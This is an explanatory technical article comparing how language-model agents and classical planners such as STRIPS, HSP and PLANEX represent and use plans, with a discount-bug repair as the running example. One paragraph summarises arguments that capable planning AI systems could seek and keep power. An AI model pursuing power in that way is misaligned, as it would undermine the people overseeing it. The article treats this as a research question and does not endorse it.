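# Explicit plans in language-model agents compared with classical AI planners

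## Plans, planners and the software around language models

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions, and their order, in advance to reach a goal. The best-studied kind of planning program is the classical planner. Given descriptions of a starting state and a goal, and a formal description of what each action requires and changes, it searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Language-model agents are much newer. Such an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's text. It often produces writing that looks like planning, such as lines of reasoning, numbered steps or a to-do list. People use the word "plan" for the output of both kinds of software, but whether it means the same thing in both cases depends on how each kind works.

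### What happens in one call

A language model takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in a call to the model behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software outside the model first assembles the prompt, which is all the instructions and other text for that call. A conversion step turns the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary (typically a word or a piece of one). The model then produces new tokens one after another. The call ends once a second conversion has turned them back into text.

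A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, therefore calls language models stateless, meaning that the surrounding program has to rebuild and resend whatever the next call should take into account. A list of steps that a model writes in its third call can affect the fortieth only if some program has kept the list and either includes it in the fortieth call's input or acts on it directly.

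The context window also limits how much a program can send. It is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a size of one million tokens for its current Claude models and 200,000 for older ones. The instructions, tool descriptions, every file the agent has read and the model's own reasoning all take up room. According to the same page, accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, so the model may make poorer use of a plan even while the plan is still in the input.

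### From calls to an agent

A model that only produces text cannot open a file or run a test. Tool calls close that gap. A tool is an operation that a program offers to the model, such as reading a file, and a tool call is a piece of structured output that names the tool and its arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The model's input contains a description of the tool and later the tool's result, never the code behind it. The exchange runs in a loop:

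1. A program sends the model the task and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The model's output contains one or more tool calls.
3. The program runs them.
4. The program sends a new request with the original messages, the model's output and the results.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until an output contains no tool call, or some limit ends the run.

The program that does all this is the scaffold, which many developers call the harness. The transcript is the growing record of instructions, reasoning, actions and observations that the scaffold feeds back to the model.

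A scaffold can be very small. Valente built one called Ark for teaching and research, with a central loop of 18 lines of Python. Each pass gets the next tool request from the model, runs the tool and appends the result to a record. The loop ends when the model outputs an action named "finish", or after a maximum number of passes. A 33-line system prompt (standing instructions sent with every call) requires each answer to contain a brief thought, one action and its input. The five available actions are listing files, reading a file, searching for text, running the tests, and finishing by handing over a patch. With a small OpenAI model, Ark solved eight of ten short maintenance tasks, averaging about seven tool calls per task. Valente ran each task only once, so the score is rough, but it shows that an agent can complete such tasks even though no part of its program stores a plan. Codex and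 OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, are far larger programs but have the same basic loop, according to Valente's comparison.

Agents differ more in what they put into the transcript than in the loop they run. Ark's history records each step's tool, arguments and output, but not the thought. It also covers only the last four steps, plus a short summary of the files read and the searches made so far. A plan that the model writes into a thought is therefore gone by the next call. Bolin shows that Codex instead puts the model's reasoning back into the input with the tool call and its result, and begins each new prompt with the whole previous prompt. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context window by default for its newer models, but for older ones it drops the reasoning from previous turns once the user sends a new message.

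When the context window fills up, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so users cannot read some of what passes from earlier calls to later ones.

### Model and scaffold

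The model and the scaffold are separate, though they often come from the same company under similar names. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

Either the model or the software around it can determine the order of steps. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, including what determines each agent's next step. In nine of them, the model's output does so by naming the next tool. Aider, by contrast, gives the model no tools, and the user picks the files and starts each round of edits. Agentless runs ten stages in a fixed order, and each call to the model is a single exchange that carries nothing over from the others. Prometheus combines the two approaches, with the model's output selecting the tools within a stage and conditions in the code, such as whether the agent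 has reproduced the bug, controlling the move to the next stage.

An agent that fixes bugs may locate the faulty code first and then write a patch. In Agentless, a programmer chose that order in advance and wrote it into the pipeline, so the plan is part of the scaffold. In Codex, the model may have written the order into a list using update_plan, a tool that Codex provides alongside its tool for running commands. In that case, the plan starts as model output. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, see practice moving toward a mixed arrangement in which developers define explicit transitions between states and models make the local decisions, so in many systems the plan will come partly from the scaffold and partly from the model.

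### One repair, written three ways

Suppose an online shop is supposed to give a discount on orders of 100 dollars or more, but a customer who spends exactly 100 dollars pays full price. One of the ten tasks that Valente gave Ark is a small software repair of this sort. The agent has to find the bug, write a test that fails because of it, patch the code, and rerun the tests to check the patch.

A classical planner does not work on the shop's code itself. Someone first has to describe the situation, the goal and the available actions in a formal language, including, say, that nobody can patch a bug before locating it. The planner then searches for an order of actions that satisfies the description. Its output might be:

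```
locate-bug
write-test
patch-code
verify-patch
```

A language model with the customer's complaint in its input, and a tool for keeping lists, might produce this after its first few actions:

```
[x] Find where the discount is calculated
[ ] Write a test for an order of exactly $100
[ ] Fix the comparison
[ ] Run all the tests
```

Another agent might write no list at all. Its transcript, with the actions on the left and the results on the right, could look like this:

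```
find_text "discount"         pricing.py, line 12
read_file pricing.py         if subtotal > 100: ...
edit_file test_pricing.py    saved
run_tests                    1 failed
edit_file pricing.py         saved
run_tests                    all passed
```

All three look like plans and put the work in the same order, but they play different roles in the systems that hold them. The planner's sequence exists as a data structure before the first action, and a search over the formal description produced each step. The to-do list also exists before most of the work, but it is text. It can affect later steps by being in the model's input or through whatever the scaffold does with it. A reader can pick out the same stages in the transcript afterwards, although nothing in it names them in advance.

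In six of its ten runs, Ark went through the same sequence: list the files, read a file, propose a patch, apply the patch, run the tests. Part of this regularity has causes other than a plan. The system prompt forbids the model from changing a file it has not read, and the program, rather than the model, applies the patch once the user has approved it. The record of actions does not show whether the rest of the regularity came from a plan that the agent was following.

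Agents that work without a list are fairly common. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) scores models on several traits, including how regularly they state what they will do next. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, and models at that end announce a next step at almost every turn. GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini scored lowest. Models at that end either read files and execute commands without stating a plan, or plan once at the start and then run long batches of commands. The score covers only what the models write, so a low score does not show what happened in the computation behind the actions.

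Even where there is a written thought before every action, its role is not obvious. In a survey of agent research, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the probability that an agent produces a thought *z* and then an action *a* at time *t*, given the history *h* up to then, as a product:

π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π_reason(zₜ | hₜ) · π_exec(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The probability of a thought followed by an action, given the history, is the probability of the thought given the history multiplied by the probability of the action given the history and the thought. One can split the probability of any two successive outputs in this way, so the formula holds whether an agent's actions depend heavily on its thoughts or barely at all, and only experiments can show which is true of a particular agent.

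### Why the difference matters

Some arguments about dangerous AI depend on whether a system makes and executes plans. The worry is that power is useful for nearly any objective, so a capable system that plans toward objectives would have an incentive to gain power and keep it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists planning as one of three properties that define the systems his argument covers. A system meets this condition if it comes close enough to planning that one can predict its behaviour on that basis, whatever algorithms or forms of representation it uses. By this standard, any of the three repairs above might come from a planning system, and the presence of a list does not by itself show whether a system plans. How many AI systems the argument covers is a separate question. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) leaves open whether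 a sufficiently capable AI system has to be agentic, but presents it as likely that people will choose to build increasingly agentic ones.

Other writers focus on a system's parts and how they connect. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether existing AI systems can have wellbeing, describes a language agent as a language model inside a larger architecture that makes long-term planning possible. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives more weight to behaviour, and proposes assessing agency from patterns of behaviour over time, not only from the presence of components.

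Both approaches can mislead. Rombaut points out that studies of recorded runs treat agents as black boxes. If agents with shorter runs succeed more often, the recordings cannot tell whether the scaffold forced an early stop, used a good search method or simply had a small budget of steps. An inventory of parts has its own trouble. An agent that searches a tree of candidate patches and an agent that retries in a simple loop until the tests pass both count as "planning" agents in the surveys that Rombaut criticises, yet they differ in cost, in reliability and in how they fail. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, make much the same complaint about feature labels such as "planning" and "memory", which obscure how an agent actually runs. A useful comparison therefore needs criteria finer than the label, and it has to take the designs one at a time:

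- A classical planner searches over formal descriptions of actions and returns a sequence that reaches the goal, provided the descriptions are accurate.
- A step-by-step agent, usually on a pattern called ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), alternates a written thought with an action.
- A plan-first agent writes out the steps before it starts and then works through them.
- A tree-search agent generates several candidate thoughts or actions at a given point, evaluates them and continues from the ones that look best.
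- An agent with a skill library stores procedures that worked on earlier tasks and calls on them in later ones.
- Many coding agents keep to-do lists, plan files and memory files, which can re-enter the context window as the work goes on.
- In a hybrid system, a language model translates a request into formal input for a symbolic planner, and the planner does the searching.

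## How a classical planner represents goals, actions and plans

Classical planning takes much of its vocabulary from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program that planned a robot's movements. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) calls the formal representation of an action an operator, so the program's plans were sequences of operators. The name STRIPS now usually refers to the language for stating planning problems, not to the original program.

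### The parts of a planning problem

The 1971 program described the world in formulas of first-order logic and used a theorem prover to work out what followed from them. The usual modern version is simpler. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, write a problem as P = ⟨A, O, I, G⟩, where:

- A is a set of facts, each of which can be true or false.
- O is a set of operators. Each has a list of preconditions, a list of facts that it adds and a list of facts that it deletes.
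- I is the set of facts that are true at the start.
- G is the set of facts that must be true at the end.

A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact not in the set is false. A state satisfies the goal G if it contains every fact in G, whatever else it contains.

The bug repair from the previous section fits into four facts and four operators (with slightly shorter names than before):

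| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `locate` | none | `located` | none |
| `write-test` | `located` | `test` | none |
| `patch` | `located` | `patched` | `verified` |
| `verify` | `test`, `patched` | `verified` | none |

The fact `located` is true once the agent knows which code causes the bug, `test` once a test for the bug exists, `patched` once the agent has changed the code, and `verified` once the tests have passed on the current code. The initial state is empty and the goal is `verified`. The `patch` operator deletes `verified` because earlier test results no longer apply once the code changes.

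Researchers usually write classical planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which contains the facts and operators, and a problem, which contains an initial state and a goal. The same domain can be used for many problems.

```
(define (domain repair)
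  (:predicates (located) (test) (patched) (verified))
  (:action locate
    :effect (located))
  (:action write-test
    :precondition (located)
    :effect (test))
  (:action patch
    :precondition (located)
    :effect (and (patched) (not (verified))))
  (:action verify
    :precondition (and (test) (patched))
    :effect (verified)))

(define (problem discount-bug)
  (:domain repair)
  (:init)
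  (:goal (verified)))
```

In larger domains the operators have parameters. A `patch` operator with a file parameter would stand for one operator per file, and the planner would fill in the file names. PDDL specifies the form of a planner's input but not its output, so planners given the same PDDL file can return different kinds of plan.

### Valid and invalid plans

An operator is applicable in a state if all its preconditions are true there. Applying operator *a* in state *s* gives the next state:

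s′ = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

To apply an operator, the planner removes the facts on its delete list, then adds the facts on its add list. All other facts stay as they were. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain in their technical note *STRIPS* how much work this convention saves. A previous system, by Green, needed extra axioms for everything an operator left unchanged. After each movement of the robot, it might have had to prove that a box was still where it had been. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

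A plan is valid if each operator is applicable in the state where its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Here is a valid plan for the repair, with the state after each step:

```
(start)       { }
locate        { located }
write-test    { located, test }
patch         { located, test, patched }
verify        { located, test, patched, verified }
```

The shorter sequence `locate`, `patch`, `verify` is invalid. After two steps the state is {`located`, `patched`}, and `verify` is not applicable because its precondition `test` is false. The sequence `locate`, `write-test`, `patch`, `verify`, `patch` is also invalid. Every operator is applicable, but the last one deletes `verified`, so the final state does not satisfy the goal. A simple program can catch either fault from the operator descriptions alone, before anyone changes the shop's code.

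### Searching with the operators

STRIPS finds plans by means-ends analysis, identifying what is missing and then looking for an operator that would supply it. On the repair problem, it would first try to prove `verified` from the empty initial state, and fail. Since `verify` adds the missing fact, its preconditions, `test` and `patched`, would become new goals. The operators `write-test` and `patch` would achieve these goals, but both depend on `locate`, which can be applied immediately. STRIPS would then apply `locate` and return to the goals still open.

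The resulting plan can be longer than necessary. In one of Fikes and Nilsson's test problems, the robot had to turn on a light switch high on a wall by pushing a box under it and climbing up. STRIPS produced a plan in which the robot climbs onto the box, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch and climbs back on.

Another approach is to search forward from the initial state, applying operators until some state satisfies the goal. The repair problem is tiny. Four facts allow 16 states, only six of which are reachable. In a problem with hundreds of facts, a program cannot try everything, so it needs an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. Bonet and Geffner show how to compute such an estimate from the operators themselves. The cost g(p) of making a fact *p* true, starting from state *s*, is:

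- 0, if *p* is already true in *s*;
- otherwise 1 + g(preconditions of the operator), using whichever operator that adds *p* gives the smallest total.

The calculation ignores delete lists. That leaves the question of what to do when an operator has several preconditions. The additive estimate, h-add, sums their costs, while the max estimate, h-max, takes only the largest. From the empty initial state of the repair problem:

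- g(`located`) = 1, since `locate` has no preconditions.
- g(`test`) = 1 + 1 = 2, and g(`patched`) = 1 + 1 = 2.
- With h-max, g(`verified`) = 1 + max(2, 2) = 3.
- With h-add, g(`verified`) = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

The true cost is 4. The additive estimate is too high because it pays for `locate` twice, once on the way to the test and once on the way to the patch. The max estimate is too low because it counts only one of those two branches. It can never be too high, since making several facts true costs at least as much as making the most expensive of them true. The additive estimate has no such guarantee, but it takes account of every precondition, which makes a difference further along the plan:

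| State | h-max | h-add | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| {`located`} | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| {`located`, `test`} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {`located`, `test`, `patched`} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all four facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Writing the test brings the agent one step closer to the goal, but h-max stays at 2 because the patch is still missing and its estimate is as high as the test's was. The h-add estimate falls at every step.

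At each step, Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP moves to a successor state with the lowest h-add estimate, breaking ties at random. In the first round of a 1998 planning competition, it solved 82 of 140 problems, while the other three planners solved 63 or 64 each, though HSP often took longer or found longer plans. This kind of search can miss a solution that exists, so HSP's successor, HSP2, keeps a list of unexplored states and continues from the one with the lowest value of *g* + 5*h*, where *g* is the number of steps so far and *h* is the h-add estimate. Weighting *h* this heavily tends to make the search faster but the plans longer.

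### How hard planning can get

Planning is hard in general, even with good estimates. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and computer scientists generally assume that they are harder than NP-complete problems.

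A program can check whether some plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another without using much memory. It tries every possible state as the halfway point and repeats the check on each half. At any time it has to store only one halfway state for each level of halving, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of N. However, the search can take a very long time, because with *n* facts there are 2ⁿ states to try at each level, and even the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

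Unlike Bonet and Geffner's definition, Bylander's allows an operator to run when its preconditions are false, but it then has no effect. Under that rule, `locate`, `patch`, `verify`, `write-test`, `verify` would solve the repair problem, because the first `verify` would do nothing. The difference does not affect whether a solution exists, since one can always drop the steps that do nothing.

The result holds even if operators have at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two effects. All four repair operators are within those limits. If `patch` did not delete `verified`, each would have only positive preconditions and a single effect, and Bylander gives an algorithm that solves every problem of that kind in polynomial time. If no operator deletes facts, an agent never has to redo anything, so a shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are facts, and the problem is at worst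 NP-complete.

When each operator has one precondition and one effect, which may be negative, nobody has proved either that planning is in NP or that it is PSPACE-hard, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a logic solver to look for problems of this kind whose shortest plans are as long as possible. With five facts, the longest such plan has 29 actions, close to the 31 needed to visit all 32 states. With six facts, it has 39 out of a conceivable 63, and proving that this is the maximum took about two weeks on one processor core.

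All of this concerns the worst case. Bylander also cites work showing that, under certain assumptions about which problems come up, most can be solved efficiently, and HSP's results suggest the same. But a planner for arbitrary STRIPS problems cannot be guaranteed to finish quickly.

### Plans that keep their reasons

When a forward search finds a plan, it outputs only a sequence of actions. The list `locate`, `write-test`, `patch`, `verify` does not show why `write-test` is included or whether it has to come before `patch`, though anyone with the operator descriptions can work this out.

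A partial-order planner keeps it there. Instead of extending a sequence one state at a time, it works on an unfinished plan, adding steps and constraints until nothing is missing. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (the letters stand for "partial-order causal-link") defines such a plan as a set of actions, a set of causal links, a set of ordering constraints, and a set of bindings that give values to the operators' parameters. A causal link records that one step is in the plan to make a particular fact true for another step. The repair plan has five, if the goal counts as the precondition of a dummy step called `Finish`:

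```
locate       --located-->    write-test
locate       --located-->    patch
write-test   --test-->       verify
patch        --patched-->    verify
verify       --verified-->   Finish
```

Each link implies that its first step comes before its second. No link or constraint orders `write-test` and `patch`, so the plan represents two valid sequences, one for each order. The planner leaves the order open until something forces a choice. The lecture *The Partial Order Causal Link Search Space* (2019) explains that the purpose is to delay that commitment during planning, not to run steps in parallel later.

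Suppose the agent also wants to tidy up the code it has changed, and the planner adds a second `patch` step to do so. If that step came after `verify`, it would delete `verified`, which `Finish` requires. The step would then be a threat to the causal link from `verify` to `Finish`. The standard way to remove a threat, given in Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, is to put the threatening step before the link's first step or after its second. Nothing can come after `Finish`, so the tidying has to come before `verify`. If neither order is consistent with the rest of the plan, the planner has to backtrack and try something else, perhaps adding a second `verify` after the tidying.

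With the links in place, a program can find the problem by looking at the second `patch` and the one link it would break, without running through the whole sequence again. The links also show which steps an interruption could affect. If somebody deletes the new test file before the tests have run, the link from `write-test` to `verify` shows that `verify` has lost its precondition.

### Tasks and methods

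Many jobs already have a known procedure, and rebuilding it from single operators every time would be wasteful. Hierarchical planning lets a person write the procedure down. In its most common form, which Bercher, Höller and colleagues describe in a report on two workshops, the hierarchy is made of tasks and is usually called a hierarchical task network (HTN). Doghouz's *Hierarchical Planning in AI* distinguishes state-based goals, which are conditions to make true, such as `verified`, from task-based goals, which are jobs to carry out, such as `repair-bug`.

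Primitive tasks correspond to operators, and the agent can carry them out directly. A compound task has methods instead. Each method lists subtasks that together accomplish the task, with constraints on their order and sometimes a condition for using the method. For the repair they might look like this:

```
repair-bug
    method:                       locate, then cover-bug, then patch, then verify

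cover-bug
    method 1, if test is true:    no steps
    method 2, if test is false:   write-test
```

The planner starts with `repair-bug` and replaces it with the four subtasks of its only method. It then replaces `cover-bug` using the second method, because `test` is false in the initial state. This leaves only primitive tasks, in the order `locate`, `write-test`, `patch`, `verify`. Each operator's preconditions must still be true when the planner applies it.

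Patching before writing the test is a valid STRIPS plan for the same problem, but the HTN planner will not return it because no method produces that order. Methods can therefore express rules that the goal does not, such as a team's policy of writing tests first. They also record the purpose of each step within a larger task. A causal link shows that `write-test` achieves a precondition of `verify`, while the hierarchy shows that `write-test` is part of covering the bug with a test.

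The planner can find only the solutions its methods allow. If the methods for `cover-bug` left out the case where no test exists, the planner would find no solution to the repair problem, even though the operators are enough to solve it. A method may also contain the same task it breaks down. For instance, a repair method could apply a patch, run the tests and start the repair again if they fail. If methods can do this without restriction, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a solution exists.

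### Carrying out the plan

Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an operator, which changes a description of the world during planning, from the action routine that makes the robot move. In their robot system, a program separate from the planner, called PLANEX, ran the routines. Fikes designed PLANEX to carry out only the part of a plan that the task still required, and to repeat steps where necessary (*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, 1971).

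Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain how it does this. Making a completely new plan after every action would avoid many of the problems of acting in the real world, but they judged that too expensive. PLANEX therefore has to find out, at each step, whether the plan has worked so far, which part of it should run next, and whether that part can run in the current state. A list of operators is not enough for this. The program also needs to know what each operator is for, so Fikes and colleagues store the plan in a triangle table. The repair plan would look like this:

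```
                  from:   locate      write-test   patch       verify
1  before locate
2  before write-test      located*
3  before patch           located*    test
4  before verify          located     test*        patched*
5  goal                   located     test         patched     verified*
```

Each column lists the facts that one step adds and repeats each fact in the rows below until a later step deletes it. An asterisk marks a fact that the step in that row needs or, in the last row, that the goal needs. The full table also has a column on the left for facts that the plan needs from the initial state. That column is empty here because the repair starts with no facts.

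From this table a program can read off what must be true for the plan to succeed from any given step onward. For `patch`, it takes row 3 and all the rows below, but only the columns of the steps before `patch`. The marked facts in that block, which Fikes and colleagues call a kernel, are `located` and `test`. Those are the facts that the rest of the plan needs and will not produce itself. PLANEX checks the kernels from the end of the plan backward and acts on the first one that is true:

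| Check, in this order | If true |
|---|---|
| `verified` | stop |
| `test` and `patched` | run `verify` |
| `located` and `test` | run `patch` |
| `located` | run `write-test` |
| nothing required | run `locate` |

If everything goes as expected, the agent runs the four steps in order. If it finds while locating the bug that someone has already written a test for it, `located` and `test` are both true, and the agent goes straight to `patch`. If a colleague edits the code after the tests pass, `verified` becomes false again, and the agent reruns the tests without repeating the rest of the plan.

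A failing test is harder to handle. Suppose `verify` runs and the new test still fails. If the agent marks `patched` as false, its next step is `patch` again. If it only leaves `verified` false, `test` and `patched` are still true, so it will run the same tests on the same code forever. This kind of monitoring works only as well as the system turns its observations into facts.

PLANEX could also change the details of a step. Fikes and colleagues replace the particular rooms and boxes in a plan with variables where they can, so a robot that finds a door locked on its way to a third room may be able to use the same plan to go through a fourth. PLANEX would have corrected the light-switch plan too. Climbing onto the box and off again leaves the robot where it was, so the backward check would skip both steps. If no kernel is true, STRIPS has to make a new plan. This never happens in the repair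 example because the last check requires nothing.

Triangle tables also let STRIPS reuse all or part of an old plan as a single "macro-operator" in a new one. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) later proposed a robot programming language based on them.

### Where the operators come from

Fikes and Nilsson wrote the STRIPS operators themselves rather than having the program learn them. A plan's validity depends on these operators' descriptions of actions, not on what the robot can do, so a valid plan is only as reliable as the descriptions. For example, the plan for the light switch was valid even though the real robot could neither climb boxes nor turn on light switches.

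The repair operators have similar weaknesses. They allow the patch to come before the test. Nobody would then see the test fail on the faulty code, so a test that passes with or without the bug would go unnoticed. Making `test` a precondition of `patch` would fix the order, although the test could still be a bad one. The `verify` operator also always adds `verified`, even though the tests could fail. A planner cannot detect either problem because it relies only on the operators.

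The description leaves out most of the difficulty of the actual repair. The `patch` operator covers any change to the code, right or wrong, so whoever or whatever carries it out still has to find the comparison `subtotal > 100` and change it to `subtotal >= 100`. One could write more detailed operators, down to individual edits, but somebody would have to describe how each edit affects the program's behaviour, and the planner would have far more options to search. Some researchers now have language models write the formal descriptions, which saves labour, but the descriptions may be wrong.

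## Seven criteria for a represented plan

STRIPS and PLANEX together store a plan, predict the effects of actions, check the goal and act on the plan, but another system may do only some of these things. An agent may write a to-do list that has no effect on its actions, and a program may look several moves ahead without storing a plan. A list of separate criteria is therefore more useful than a yes-or-no definition. The seven criteria below apply to represented plans, which a system holds as a structure, and not to plans that an observer attributes to a system based on its behaviour.

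No single author proposes these seven together. This reference assembles the list from work on planning and philosophy, and the tests are its own.

1. Distinct structure. Some part of the system describes actions still to come, and a person or program can read, store and edit that part separately from the rest. Test: copy the plan out, change one step and put it back.
2. Goal condition. The system holds a statement of what must be true at the end, checkable without reference to the steps. Test: hide the record of what the agent did and look only at the final state. "An order of exactly 100 dollars gets the discount" passes this test, and "every item on the list has a tick" fails it.
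3. Action model. The system holds a description of what each action requires and changes. Test: name a state and an action, and ask for the resulting state without carrying out the action.
4. Step structure. The plan encodes order, dependency or hierarchy among its steps. Any one of these is enough. Test: pick two steps and see whether the plan itself settles which comes first, whether one needs the other, or which larger task they belong to.
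5. Choice by foresight. Before acting, the system compares at least two options by their predicted outcomes. Test: make the prediction for the preferred option worse and leave everything else alone. At some point the choice should change.
6. Control. The plan makes a difference to what the system does. Test: edit a step, leave everything else alone, and see whether the action changes to match.
7. Monitoring and revision. The system compares what happened with what the plan expected, and a mismatch can change the plan or the system's place in it. Test: secretly undo the effect of a finished step, then see whether the system registers the failed expectation and changes what it does next.

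Criteria 2 to 5 generalise features of classical planners: the goal, the operators, the order or links between steps, and the search. The other three draw on arguments about what it means to hold a plan and to use one.

### What counts as explicit

One might think that information is explicit whenever it exists somewhere as a separate item. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that explicitness depends more on how quickly a system can get at the information and use it. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the four conditions that Kirsh arrived at:

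- The symbols are easy to separate from one another.
- It is trivial to tell which symbol each one is and what it means.
- The system can read a symbol in constant time, that is, within a fixed limit.
- What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time.

By this standard, a causal link makes the reason for a step in the repair plan more explicit than a bare sequence does, because a program can look up the reason in the link but has to work it out from the operators if it has only the sequence.

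The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley objected that the constant-time requirement is too strict, because almost no natural-language sentence would count as explicit. Most plans in language-model agents consist of sentences, so the first criterion keeps Kirsh's requirement of separate, readable parts but drops the time limit.

Steiner objects instead that accounts based on ease of access confuse the properties of a representation with the abilities of whatever reads it, and information that a system could use with information that it is using. The list has separate criteria for usable information and information in use. A plan file that the scaffold never loads meets the first criterion and fails the sixth. It also helps to specify which component is the reader, because a to-do list in free-form English may be readable to the model while the scaffold can treat it only as a string of characters.

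### Plans as programs and plans as communication

How much a plan has to contain depends on what will carry it out. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, contrast two views. On the plan-as-program view, an executor runs the plan as an interpreter runs a computer program. The executor is simple and works the same way in every domain. It performs the listed actions, checks only the conditions the planner specified, and returns control to the planner when something goes wrong. On the plan-as-communication view, using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. The agent keeps deciding what to do as it goes, using the plan alongside other resources, such as what it can see and what it already knows.

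Agre and Chapman have four objections to the first view:

1. Such plans are too hard to make. If plans are programs, then planning is automatic programming. Chapman had already proved discouraging results about its complexity, and they get worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic.
2. The world is unpredictable. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find the door closed, or may notice a pen on a desk just outside. A planner can add a branch for an event that it anticipates, but every other surprise calls for a new plan, and a simple executor may not recognise the surprise.
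3. The plans need too much detail, because a simple executor cannot fill anything in. A library of subplans can hide some of the detail, but each subplan then has to work whatever the circumstances, which makes it hard to write.
4. Something has to connect the text of the plan to the things in front of the agent. The instruction `PUT-ON(A,B)` is useful only to an executor that can find A and B. That would be easy if every object had a bar code, but picking out the right suitcase at an airport takes work and knowledge.

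The first objection rests on general results, such as Bylander's, which don't show how hard typical problems are. The second applies only partly to PLANEX, which skips ahead if someone has already written the test. But PLANEX can use an opportunity only if it makes the plan's own facts true. If the plan is to walk to the kitchen and pick up the pen there, PLANEX would walk past a pen on the desk because the plan doesn't mention it. The last two objections matter most for language-model agents. A model that reads "fix the discount code" can look for the right file and supply the missing details, but it can also misread or ignore the plan.

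People can act on very incomplete plans. Agre and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away, and all three got there. The directions left out a detour around a fence and mentioned Essex Street, which had no sign near the crossing. The phrase "left up the hill" worked because a walker at that corner could see only one hill. Three walkers are too few to measure how often such directions fail, but they are enough to show that a plan can work without describing most of what its user does. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose work influenced Agre and Chapman, compared plans to maps, which can omit most of the terrain because the traveller can see it too.

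The sixth criterion tests control by comparing behaviour under the original plan with behaviour under an edited one, because a plan can shape behaviour without being followed literally. Agre and Chapman saw this with spoken instructions in videotapes of pairs playing cooperative arcade games. When one player said "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. She might first have to reach the doorway, or turn right to kill a monster that would otherwise shoot her in the back. If there was no left turn and an obvious right one, she might take "left" for a slip of the tongue. Someone checking literal compliance would conclude that the instruction had failed, although it had shaped what she did.

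Agre and Chapman hypothesize that people use their own plans much as they use somebody else's. This is close to literally true of a language model, since it receives the list it wrote earlier only as text in its input.

The two views correspond to two ways of building an agent. With an enforced plan, the program uses the plan's structure to determine which step runs next. An advisory plan is text in the model's input, which the model may follow or ignore.

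### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains how a plan can be useful even to an agent that keeps deciding afresh. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats intentions as elements of partial plans. According to his later *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), by settling some questions about the future, a partial plan raises questions about means, rules out some of the answers and guides action. Suppose the agent has decided to correct the discount in `pricing.py`. It still has to work out how to change the comparison, but it no longer needs to consider rewording the shop's advertisement to say "over 100 dollars".

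*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied this idea to the design of agents with limited resources. In its architecture, a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. That benefit disappears if the agent reconsiders every question at every step. Stability over time is one of the norms Bratman proposes for plans, along with consistency and a proper fit between means and ends.

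Under the seventh criterion, an agent must therefore revise its plan when events conflict with the plan's predictions, but it need not make a new plan after every action. Too much stability is also a fault. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) considers a robot that follows its plan without checking that its operations have the intended effects. She accepts this for simple tasks in carefully engineered domains, but not for more intelligent agents in other domains.

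### Three ratings

In a language-model agent, it matters whether the program or the model does the work. Each criterion therefore gets one of three ratings:

- Met by code: ordinary program code guarantees it, whatever the model outputs.
- Left to the model: the design gives the model the material or the opportunity, and the rest depends on what the model does.
- Absent: the design provides for it in neither way.

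A plan might require an agent to write the test before the patch. If the scaffold reads that order from the plan and blocks edits to `pricing.py` until a new test has failed, the scaffold's code meets the control criterion for this step. If the plan is only text in the model's input, following the order depends on the model. If the plan is in a file that nothing ever loads, it has no control over the agent's actions.

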